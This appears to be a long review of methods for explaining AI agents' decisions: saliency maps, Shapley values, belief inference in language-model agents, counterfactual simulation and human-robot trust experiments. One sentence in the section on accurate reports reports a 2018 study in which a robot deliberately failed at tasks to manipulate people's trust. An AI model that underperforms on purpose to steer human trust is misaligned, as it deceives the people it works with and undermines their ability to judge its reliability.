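In deep reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to estimate the expected value Q(s, a) of each action, or to output a probability for each. Its input is often the pixels of a screen. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of the input that most affected the output.

Gradient methods measure the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Like any local slope, this can be zero just short of a threshold, as with the teammate's trust in the PsychSim example. Perturbation methods alter the input more, such as by blurring a patch of the screen or painting over an object, and measure how much the output changes.

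*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that earlier perturbation methods measure the wrong changes. One used the change in the state's value, and another used the change in the chosen action's value. In a chess position where a bishop move traps Black's rook and queen, removing White's queen changes the value of every move, so both methods highlight White's queen even though it plays no part in the trap.

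Their method, SARFA, scores a feature in three steps:

1. Turn the action values into shares with a softmax, which divides the exponential of each value by the sum of all the exponentials. Call the fall in the chosen action's share after the feature's removal Δp.
2. Compute shares among the other actions alone, before and after. Measure how much they differ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if nothing has changed, and set K = 1/(1 + D).
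3. Combine the two as 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either is low.

The next table shows the three measures for the scout with one alarm and two declarations. Suppose rescuing the hostage adds 50 units whichever declaration the scout makes.

| | Remove the alarm | Remove the hostage |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the value of "dangerous" | +0.45 | −50 |
| Half the squared change in the best value | 0.4 | 1,250 |
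| SARFA score | 0.74 | 0 |

Only SARFA identifies the alarm as the reason for the warning. The older measures track how much each input affects the values, and the hostage affects them much more than the alarm does.

SARFA has weaknesses too. If the scout can also bar the door, the alarm's score drops from 0.74 to 0.31, although removing the alarm still changes the choice. The score drops partly because the alarm makes "safe" much worse compared with barring the door. SARFA treats changes among the rejected actions as a sign of irrelevance, even though an input can decide a choice by making the alternative worse. The score also depends on the units of reward. With only the two declarations, multiplying all rewards by 10 would raise it from 0.74 to 0.99 without changing any choice.

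Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved puzzles with or without them.

| | No map | SARFA | Change in state value or policy | Change in action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 57% | 72% | 41% | 25% |
| Average time | 78 s | 67 s | 71 s | 102 s |

SARFA's maps helped, but players did worse with the other two kinds than with no map. (The article's text describes the maps based on action value as marginally better than none, but its figures contradict this.) The result shows that SARFA's maps make good hints, but it is weaker evidence about which pieces the chess engine's choice depended on, because a piece can help a person find the right move without having affected that choice.

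### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues trace some of the confusion to methods that don't specify what is being explained. Their framework, SVERL, computes separate Shapley values for an agent's *behaviour* (the probability of an action), the *outcome* (the reward it can expect as a result) and a *prediction* of that reward. For an outcome, hiding a feature changes what the agent does, and SVERL calculates the expected reward under the changed behaviour. For a prediction, the feature is hidden only from the model predicting the reward, so the agent's behaviour stays the same.

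The difference can reverse the sign of a score. At a belief of 95%, the scout's warning is worth −1.85, while the "safe" report it would have given without the alarms is worth −9.5. The alarms therefore improve the outcome by 7.65 units, or 3.825 each. But they also lower the scout's forecast from −0.5 to −1.85, so each alarm contributes −0.675 to the prediction. An engineer who saw only the prediction scores might conclude that the sensors were harmful.

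A feature can also affect behaviour without affecting the outcome. At the first junction in the road-sign example, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign gets credit for the right turn but not for the reward. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays well always draws, so no square helps to predict the result and all nine prediction scores are zero. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks have the highest outcome scores, because the agent might fail to block if it couldn't see them.

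Computing exact Shapley values requires the agent's response to every subset of features, and 16 features have 65,536 subsets. Beechey and colleagues describe a 16-square game of Minesweeper, with about 175,000 states, as near the limit of exact computation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains a network to estimate Shapley values in a single pass and can update them while the agent is still learning. Continuous states remain difficult because the method depends on how often the agent visits each state.

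### Do saliency maps show causes?

People often treat a saliency map as evidence of an agent's strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at 11 papers and found 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of these tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims by changing the game's state instead of its pixels, so that every altered screen was valid. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Maps often light up around a gap in the wall, which observers have taken as a sign that the agent aims for gaps. When the researchers shifted the wall sideways, or mirrored it together with the ball and paddle, the bright area didn't follow the gap.

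In Amidar, a maze game, the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the agent's own figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it at intervals. The agent collected less reward, by amounts that depended on the alteration, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated (0.04 to 0.27). Enemies near the agent were also no more salient than distant ones, even when the researchers changed the enemies' positions. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but can't establish them.

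The Breakout test is clearer evidence against the claim about gaps than against the map's accuracy, because an accurate map would also be lopsided if the agent had learned a habit that worked only on one side of the wall. The Amidar result is stronger evidence against the maps' accuracy, because the agent's behaviour changed and the maps did not. Both results come from the same training method, tested on only two games.

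One later response has been to measure saliency systematically. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach to study patterns of attention in agents. It also cites a 2021 study in which agents' attention moved closer to human gaze during training as their performance improved. Such measurements allow comparisons between agents and between training stages, but they are no better evidence of causation than the saliency maps they are computed from.

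Another difficulty is that nobody knows a deep network's true reasons, so nobody can check a map against them. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes a fully known version of the Atari console as a test case for explanation methods. Even a correct map would be incomplete, because, as Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, the features behind an action don't show how it serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

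### Do language models choose by expected value?

A language model acting as an agent has no list of reward weights to inspect, but experimenters can vary the probabilities and payoffs in its instructions and see when its choice changes. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered seven models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. The table shows how often four of them took the gamble.

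| Model | Gamble worth more | Equal | Gamble worth less |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 28% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 26% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 57% | 54% |

GPT-5.2 chose almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would. GPT-4o-mini, an older, smaller model, accepted more than half of the bad gambles. When the options were equal, six of the seven models took the gamble less than 40% of the time. Their critical point may therefore lie slightly above equality, as it would for a risk-averse person.

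Another test multiplies every payoff by the same amount, which should not change the choices of an agent that maximizes expected value. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), GPT-4o played six versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which a point was worth either $50 or $5,000. The three average choice frequencies were 0.95, 0.96 and 0.08 at $50 a point, and 0.95, 0.97 and 0.04 at $5,000. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o maximizes expected value, since a model that ignored payoffs would also pass.

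Models' choices sometimes depend on other things that shouldn't matter, such as the language a game is written in. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found similar choices at ordinary and high payoffs within each language, but models often reversed their behaviour when the game switched from English to Vietnamese. When the game was in Vietnamese and the payoffs were a tenth of their usual size, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently misread the units and maximised its penalties instead of minimising them. All the models in these two payoff studies are now old.

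How often a model chooses each action is also a poor guide to the probabilities it is using. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told models to choose randomly between two actions with stated probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 picked the likelier action in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. Three frontier models with access to a randomising tool chose the less likely action 168 to 179 times out of 960, close to the expected 166. So a model may be able to act on a probability with a tool even when its repeated direct answers don't reflect that probability.

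### Inferring beliefs and goals that nobody wrote down

An observer can't work out both an agent's beliefs and its goals from a choice alone. The scout warns when p is more than a tenth of r, its weight on time relative to health. An observer who sees the warning but knows neither number learns only that p/r is above 0.1. The scout might think danger is likely, or it might think danger is unlikely and care very little about time. To find one number, the experimenter has to fix the other, for instance by stating the payoffs of a bet. This works only if the agent adopts the stated payoffs as its own.

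*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks a model for a probability and then has it make choices with stated costs. One worked example in its prompts compares a certain cost of 50 with a 20% chance of losing 300. Paying the 50 is better because the expected loss is 60, and it remains better as long as the probability of the loss is above about 17%. If a model gave a probability of 20% but declined to pay, its choice would be inconsistent with its stated probability. Some prompts spell out the whole calculation, so success on those would show only that a model can follow the rule.

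In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number per case can account for a model's answers to many questions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including stated probabilities, plain decisions and decisions under stated conditions.

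Those conditions came in equivalent forms. A model might be told that it should act above a probability of 33%, that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet at 2:1 odds. An expected-value maximiser would treat all three alike. For the scout, the equivalent instructions would be that it should warn above a probability of 10%, or that a missed danger is nine times as bad as a needless warning.

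Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number z, between 0 and 1, from some answers and used it to predict the others. When the prompt implied a threshold τ, their most general model of the choice was

log-odds of acting = α + β(log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

Here α is a general leaning towards acting, and β measures how sharply the choice changes near the threshold. For the most capable models, the formula's predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They stayed accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on two areas and two kinds of instruction and tested it on a third area and a third kind of instruction. In less capable models, the link between z and the choice was weaker and noisier. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

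This is good evidence that capable models behave as if they held a degree of belief about a yes-or-no question. It doesn't locate that belief inside the network or show that the belief is accurate. The belief may also not last long. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while, continued from that point in several separate runs, and found that its beliefs had changed considerably during the reasoning.

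Other researchers look for beliefs inside the network. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key and open a door. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read the agent's position and other facts from the network's internal activity. They used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much the agent valued each state. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief minus that of the move the agent made.

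The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, so reasoning brought its moves closer to the best moves under its decoded beliefs and values. With reasoning, the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the decoded beliefs became less certain.

The measure depends on two estimates, and both are shaky. The inferred values predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. The model could also see the whole grid in its prompt, so some of the uncertainty may come from the probe instead of the agent. A separate experiment gives firmer evidence that information can be present without controlling the action. Editing the internal activity that encoded these facts had little effect on the model's moves, but giving it a passage of reasoning from another decision often changed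 them.

### Questioning a simulator

If someone has a simulator of the agent and its surroundings, they can study its choices without estimating beliefs or values at all. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, have a language model run the experiments. Their system, AXIS, receives a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" and a description of what happened. The language model then chooses from four kinds of query:

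- *add* puts a new vehicle on the road.
- *remove* takes a vehicle away.
- *whatif* makes a vehicle do something else from a given time.
- *what* looks up what a vehicle was doing.

The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the vehicles' movements and the resulting rewards, split into components. The language model drafts an explanation, then either sends another query or stops, for at most ten rounds. In one scenario, a car cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right. When AXIS removes that car, vehicle 0 stays in its lane, so the explanation identifies the car as the cause. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong explanation, that the other car had moved ahead and created space.

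Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models. Another model, Claude 3.5, graded the explanations from 1 to 5 against an expert's account and used them to predict each vehicle's goal and next action.

| Model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
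| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model and goal prediction improved for four, but next-action prediction improved for only two. The standard error of the scores is about 0.3 for correctness and 10 percentage points for the predictions. Twelve of the 15 differences are less than twice the standard error, so chance could account for many of them. The comparison also favours AXIS, because Gyevnár and colleagues reported its best explanation from all the rounds, chosen partly by the judge's correctness score. No people took part in the evaluation.

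AXIS did well when every driver behaved sensibly. The language models mostly failed to account for another driver's irrational behavior because they never simulated a vehicle that broke the rules. They also handled hidden vehicles poorly, either missing their influence or treating every other vehicle as hidden.

Each *remove* or *whatif* query changes only one vehicle, so it can also miss redundant causes. If two cars each blocked the lane, removing either would leave the other in the way, so neither would seem to matter, as with the scout's two alarms.

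## Turning the measures into explanations, and whether they help people

A teammate outside a building needs a sentence or two from the robot rather than a table of margins. To produce that explanation, a designer has to choose the contrast action and the inputs to mention, decide whether to state a flip value, and word the result.

### From a number to a sentence

The contrast action can change which input is critical. Suppose the scout can again bar the door. If its teammate asks why the scout didn't call the building safe, the critical input is the scout's belief in danger, but if the teammate asks why it didn't bar the door, it is the chance that the teammate listens.

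People often ask why a robot did something without naming an alternative. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) addresses such questions for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose among ready-made plans using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. The method finds every action the agent could have taken instead and keeps each reason that bears on at least one of them. If the person names an alternative, the answer is contrastive and shorter. In one example, the full answer gives six reasons why an agent fetched its own staff card on the way to the coffee machine, but only two explain why it fetched that card instead of a colleague's. In a test on 1,000 random plan trees, the median contrastive answer stayed about the same length once the full answer had more than ten reasons.

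The designer can then drop every input that could not flip the choice against that contrast, and rank the rest by how much each would have to change to flip it, relative to that input's plausible error. For goals, a minimal sufficient explanation already gives a short list.

A flip value is most useful to someone who knows something the robot doesn't. If the teammate has just seen a cleaner carry bleach into the building, they can use a threshold of 10% to judge whether this lowers the chance of danger enough to leave the gear behind. The flip value of a reward weight is more useful to the operator, who can change the weight.

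For the wording, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, wrote sentence templates for each part of a POMDP, which the robot fills in from its current model. Adapted to the scout, they would give sentences like these:

| Part of the model | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Action | I think the café is dangerous. |
| Belief | I put the chance of danger at 50%. |
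| Effects of actions | Without gear, you have a 50% chance of being hurt. |
| Observation | My chemical sensor sounded an alarm. |
| Sensor model | My sensor misses 5% of dangerous buildings. |
| Reward | The gear will protect you but slow you down a little. |

The robot computes the expected reward for each goal and picks a favourable or unfavourable sentence according to that reward's sign. With the scout's numbers, this rule would wrongly present health as a drawback of warning, because a warning has an expected health total of −0.5. Health is the reason for the warning, and choosing the sentence by the sign of health's contribution to the margin, +4.5, would give the right result.

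Explanations need different wording when goals conflict. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues use one template when the chosen option is best on the most important attribute, and another, built around "despite", when other attributes outweigh that attribute.

Here are two explanations of the scout's warning, with "safe" as the contrast action. The first gives the main goal and the second gives the critical belief.

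> I'm warning you mainly to protect your health. If I called the café safe, I would expect you to lose 5 units of health, and with a warning I expect you to lose 0.5. The warning will take about 0.9 units of your time.

> I put the chance of danger in the café at 50% because my chemical sensor sounded an alarm. I would call the café safe if that chance were below 10%.

Both explanations are accurate, but a shorter version of the first could make a close choice sound clear-cut. At a belief of 11%, "I'm warning you mainly to protect your health" would still be true, but the margin would be only 0.09, compared with 3.6 at 50%. A teammate with good reasons to doubt the alarm might ignore them because the robot sounded sure. The second explanation avoids this by showing that the robot's belief, 11%, is close to the 10% threshold. A designer could also make the robot add that the choice is close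 whenever a plausible error could change it.

### The 2016 trust experiment

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, tested explanations from PsychSim robots in the building-search game. They recruited 160 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 140. Each person worked with one of six robots on three missions of eight buildings. Putting on protective gear and taking it off each took 30 seconds. Entering a dangerous building without it killed the player's character, and the team had to search the whole town again.

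Three of the six robots were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe. In each group, one robot gave only its verdict, one added its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment") and one added the readings of its chemical sensor, camera and microphone. Trust and transparency are averages of survey answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where transparency means how well people felt they understood the robot's decisions. Compliance is the share of the robot's recommendations that people followed.

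| | Faulty, verdict only | Faulty, confidence | Faulty, readings | Perfect, verdict only | Perfect, confidence | Perfect, readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.53 | 6.27 |
| Trust in ability | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 93.0% |
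| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% | 77.4% | 94.7% | 91.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved every measure except compliance when the robot was faulty, but neither had a significant effect on any measure when the robot was perfect. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who never saw the robot fail had no reason to study what it told them.

Two features of the design may make the explanations look more helpful than they were. In their companion article, which shares most of its data with this one, Wang and colleagues report that incomplete entries occurred only among people who received explanations, so the less patient may have dropped out of those groups. Judging by the numbers recruited in each round, the people who heard only verdicts also appear to have taken part earlier than the others. Still, the rise in missions completed, from 52% to over 90%, is large.

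None of these robots worked out which belief, observation or goal its decision was most sensitive to. The experiment therefore tests that kind of ranking only indirectly, and some of what it suggests is unwelcome. In the companion article's first round, robots reported the chemical sensor and the camera but not the microphone. With the faulty robot, people then completed only 43% of missions, no better than with verdicts alone. The microphone could pick up a suspicious conversation when the camera had missed the gunmen. But if the robot called the building safe despite that reading, deleting the reading would not have changed its choice, so a list of the observations behind the choice would leave it out. An explanation should probably include the strongest evidence against the choice as well. (The comparison isn't clean, because the first-round messages also contained sentences about the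 robot's goals, which the later ones dropped.)

A teammate who knows the robot's confidence still needs the flip value. Wang and colleagues suggest that a teammate might learn to disregard the robot when its confidence is below, say, 75%. This would be a bad rule for the scout's warning at 50%, since a teammate who ignored it would lose 4 units on average. A teammate who was also given the 10% threshold would see that a 50% chance is well above the point where gear becomes worthwhile.

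### When an accurate report raises trust in a wrong model

When given explanations, people trusted the faulty robot almost as much as the perfect one. Wang and colleagues argue that this trust may have been reasonable, because a robot that helps people notice its mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't.

In a follow-up study, *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), 61 students at a US military school each worked with eight robots, one per mission. Every robot was wrong about three of the 15 buildings in its mission. Half of the robots stated their confidence, which raised trust from 2.99 to 5.07 and correct decisions from 69% to 85.1%. Compliance fell from 89.3% to 78.9%, close to the 80% of assessments that the robots got right.

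That match doesn't prove that people followed the right 80%. But if a correct decision means wearing gear exactly when there is danger, the share of all decisions in which people followed good advice is (compliance + correct decisions − robot's error rate) / 2. The next table uses this formula to estimate how people responded to good and bad advice in both experiments, using the reported 16.7% as the faulty robot's error rate in 2016.

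| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, verdict only | 78% | 57% |
| 2016, readings | 91% | 34% |
| 2016, confidence | 96% | 28% |
| 2018, verdict only | 86% | About 100% |
| 2018, confidence | 90% | 35% |

These figures are rough because they come from group averages and the 2016 players had to repeat buildings after a death. They support the view that the extra trust was mostly justified, because people followed more of the good advice and much less of the bad.

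In the 2018 experiment, people felt that they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence (3.65 out of 7, compared with 2.75 without the statements). But when asked which parts needed repair, they answered correctly only 28% of the time, compared with 41% without the statements. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who had no explanation had to work out what was wrong themselves.

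The confidence statements helped because the robot became less confident when its camera failed, and this happened because readings from its other sensors conflicted with the camera's. If nothing contradicts a broken sensor, the robot will report high confidence. The report will accurately reflect what the robot believes, but the belief will be wrong.

Several remedies exist, with uneven evidence behind them:

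- The robot can report its separate readings, so that people see conflicts between them. The 2016 results support this for decisions, but that experiment didn't test whether people could find the fault.
- It can describe the limits of its sensors, as in "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." Neither experiment tried this template.
- It can include the possibility of a broken sensor in its model, so that each miss lowers its confidence. Wang and colleagues planned this for a later version.
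- It can admit each mistake and promise to learn. They did test this, and it had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions, perhaps because no robot stayed for a second mission to show any improvement.

A robot can also plan around its teammate's trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) treats trust as a hidden variable in the robot's POMDP. In a table-clearing task with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, the robot sometimes failed deliberately, which let it adjust people's trust and improve the team's performance. Maximising trust did not always give the best results, so a rise in trust is not enough to show that an explanation worked.

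In later work on robots that learn their behaviour, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) studied how decision-tree explanations affect transparency (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*). A decision tree shows the conditions under which an agent would act differently, much as a flip value does for one input. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, a separate experiment, compared trees with explanations in words and in program code. People found the verbal explanations more usable but predicted the agent's behaviour better with a tree. People may therefore prefer a threshold explained in words but learn less from it.

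### Reward bars and saliency maps

Charts of reward components come closer to the measures described earlier. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested them on 124 students, none of them computer science majors. In a simple strategy game, an agent repeatedly chose which of four objects to attack. At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars for six types of reward, and one saw both the maps and the bars. At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a rubric.

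Students who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across the groups, reward bars had a significant effect, while saliency maps did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.012 and p = 0.086, respectively). Students also learned different things from the two. Of the 46 students who said the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen reward bars, and 10 of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when about to die had seen saliency maps.

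The reward bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It expected heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it attacked enemies and would have no reason to harm a friend later. It had learned these values while exploring at random, when it sometimes attacked friends. Only eight students noticed the fault. All eight had seen the bars, but most students who saw the bars missed it. An accurate display of a mistaken value can therefore help some people find the mistake.

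Predictions showed no such benefit. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. On three decisions, the students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. The students with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. They had to read 24 bars, one for each pairing of six reward types with four targets, along with the saliency maps. This is a reason to select a few inputs, though Anderson and colleagues tested only complete explanations.

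### How many reasons do people want?

An explanation can also be too short. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to imagine a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys them a bus ticket home. The participants ranked five explanations built from the agent's beliefs, its desires, its *valuings* (what it preferred and why) and links between earlier and later steps.

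People's favourite explanation combined a valuing (the bus was the quickest way home) with beliefs (no bicycle was available, and there was money for a ticket), and it ranked above the valuing alone. When an explanation included a valuing, the odds that people would prefer it were about 11 times as high. Beliefs multiplied the odds by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while links reduced them by 69%. Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that the single-factor explanations in some earlier systems are too short.

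For the scout, these results favour combining the two explanations above, so that the teammate hears both the main goal and the critical belief. But the survey measured which explanations people liked in one imaginary scenario. It didn't test whether the explanations improved their decisions.

In Winikoff's later study of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, the explanations people preferred were not always the kind that led to more trust. The 104 people whose answers were usable each read full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones, but people preferred them in only two of six scenarios and preferred the full version in two others. In one of those two others, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to flipping it by throwing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People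 who had never thought of throwing it may have wanted to know it was ready. Asking the person which alternative they have in mind would avoid this problem.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

### Judging an explanation by the decisions it improves

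Whether an explanation seems to help people can depend on whether researchers measure trust, felt understanding, preference, prediction or decisions. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as compliance. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed three experiments with robots in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*. They found that people's early behaviour predicted compliance better than a standard survey of their disposition to trust. In one experiment, people who scored higher on the survey complied less. A robot might therefore do better to watch how a new teammate responds to its first recommendations and explain more if they ignore good advice.

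Compliance has its own flaw, since following bad advice counts as much as following good advice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves the expected value of a person's decisions. They define three quantities:

- The *theoretic value* is the most that anyone could gain from the available information, compared with knowing only how common each state is.
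- The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain that people's decisions don't already capture.
- The *behavioural value* is the improvement when people actually receive the explanation.

Suppose 5% of buildings are dangerous and the scout's teammate must decide whether to wear gear in each one. Without the scout, their best policy is never to wear it, which is worth −0.5 per building. Acting perfectly on the sensor's reading would be worth −0.12, so the theoretic value is 0.38. A teammate who heeds 90% of warnings already achieves −0.158, so an explanation could add at most 0.038. An explanation that raised the rate to 95% would have a behavioural value of 0.019, half of that maximum.

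The method also detects when an explanation accurately reports a wrong model, provided that researchers score decisions by what was actually in the building. Suppose the sensor is broken and sounds at random, so that after an alarm the scout still believes the chance of danger is 50% when it is really 5%. Each extra warning that the teammate heeds saves 4 units on average if the sensor works, but wastes half a unit on average if it is broken. The same explanation could raise trust equally in both cases, and only the value of the decisions would differ.

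Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and output adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can help real people only by making that information easier to use. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows why results vary. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, highlighting the words that had influenced an AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. When they judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations raised or lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points. The explanations in the second task contained almost no information that people hadn't already used in their own judgements. A pilot without explanations could have shown this before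 the experiment.

Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The confidence intervals for the real and random highlights overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the choice of words. A direct test of sensitivity-based explanations would need a similar control, comparing a robot that names the inputs closest to flipping its choice with one that names inputs at random. The test should include near-ties as well as clear choices, to see whether stating the flip value stops people from treating a close decision as a firm one.
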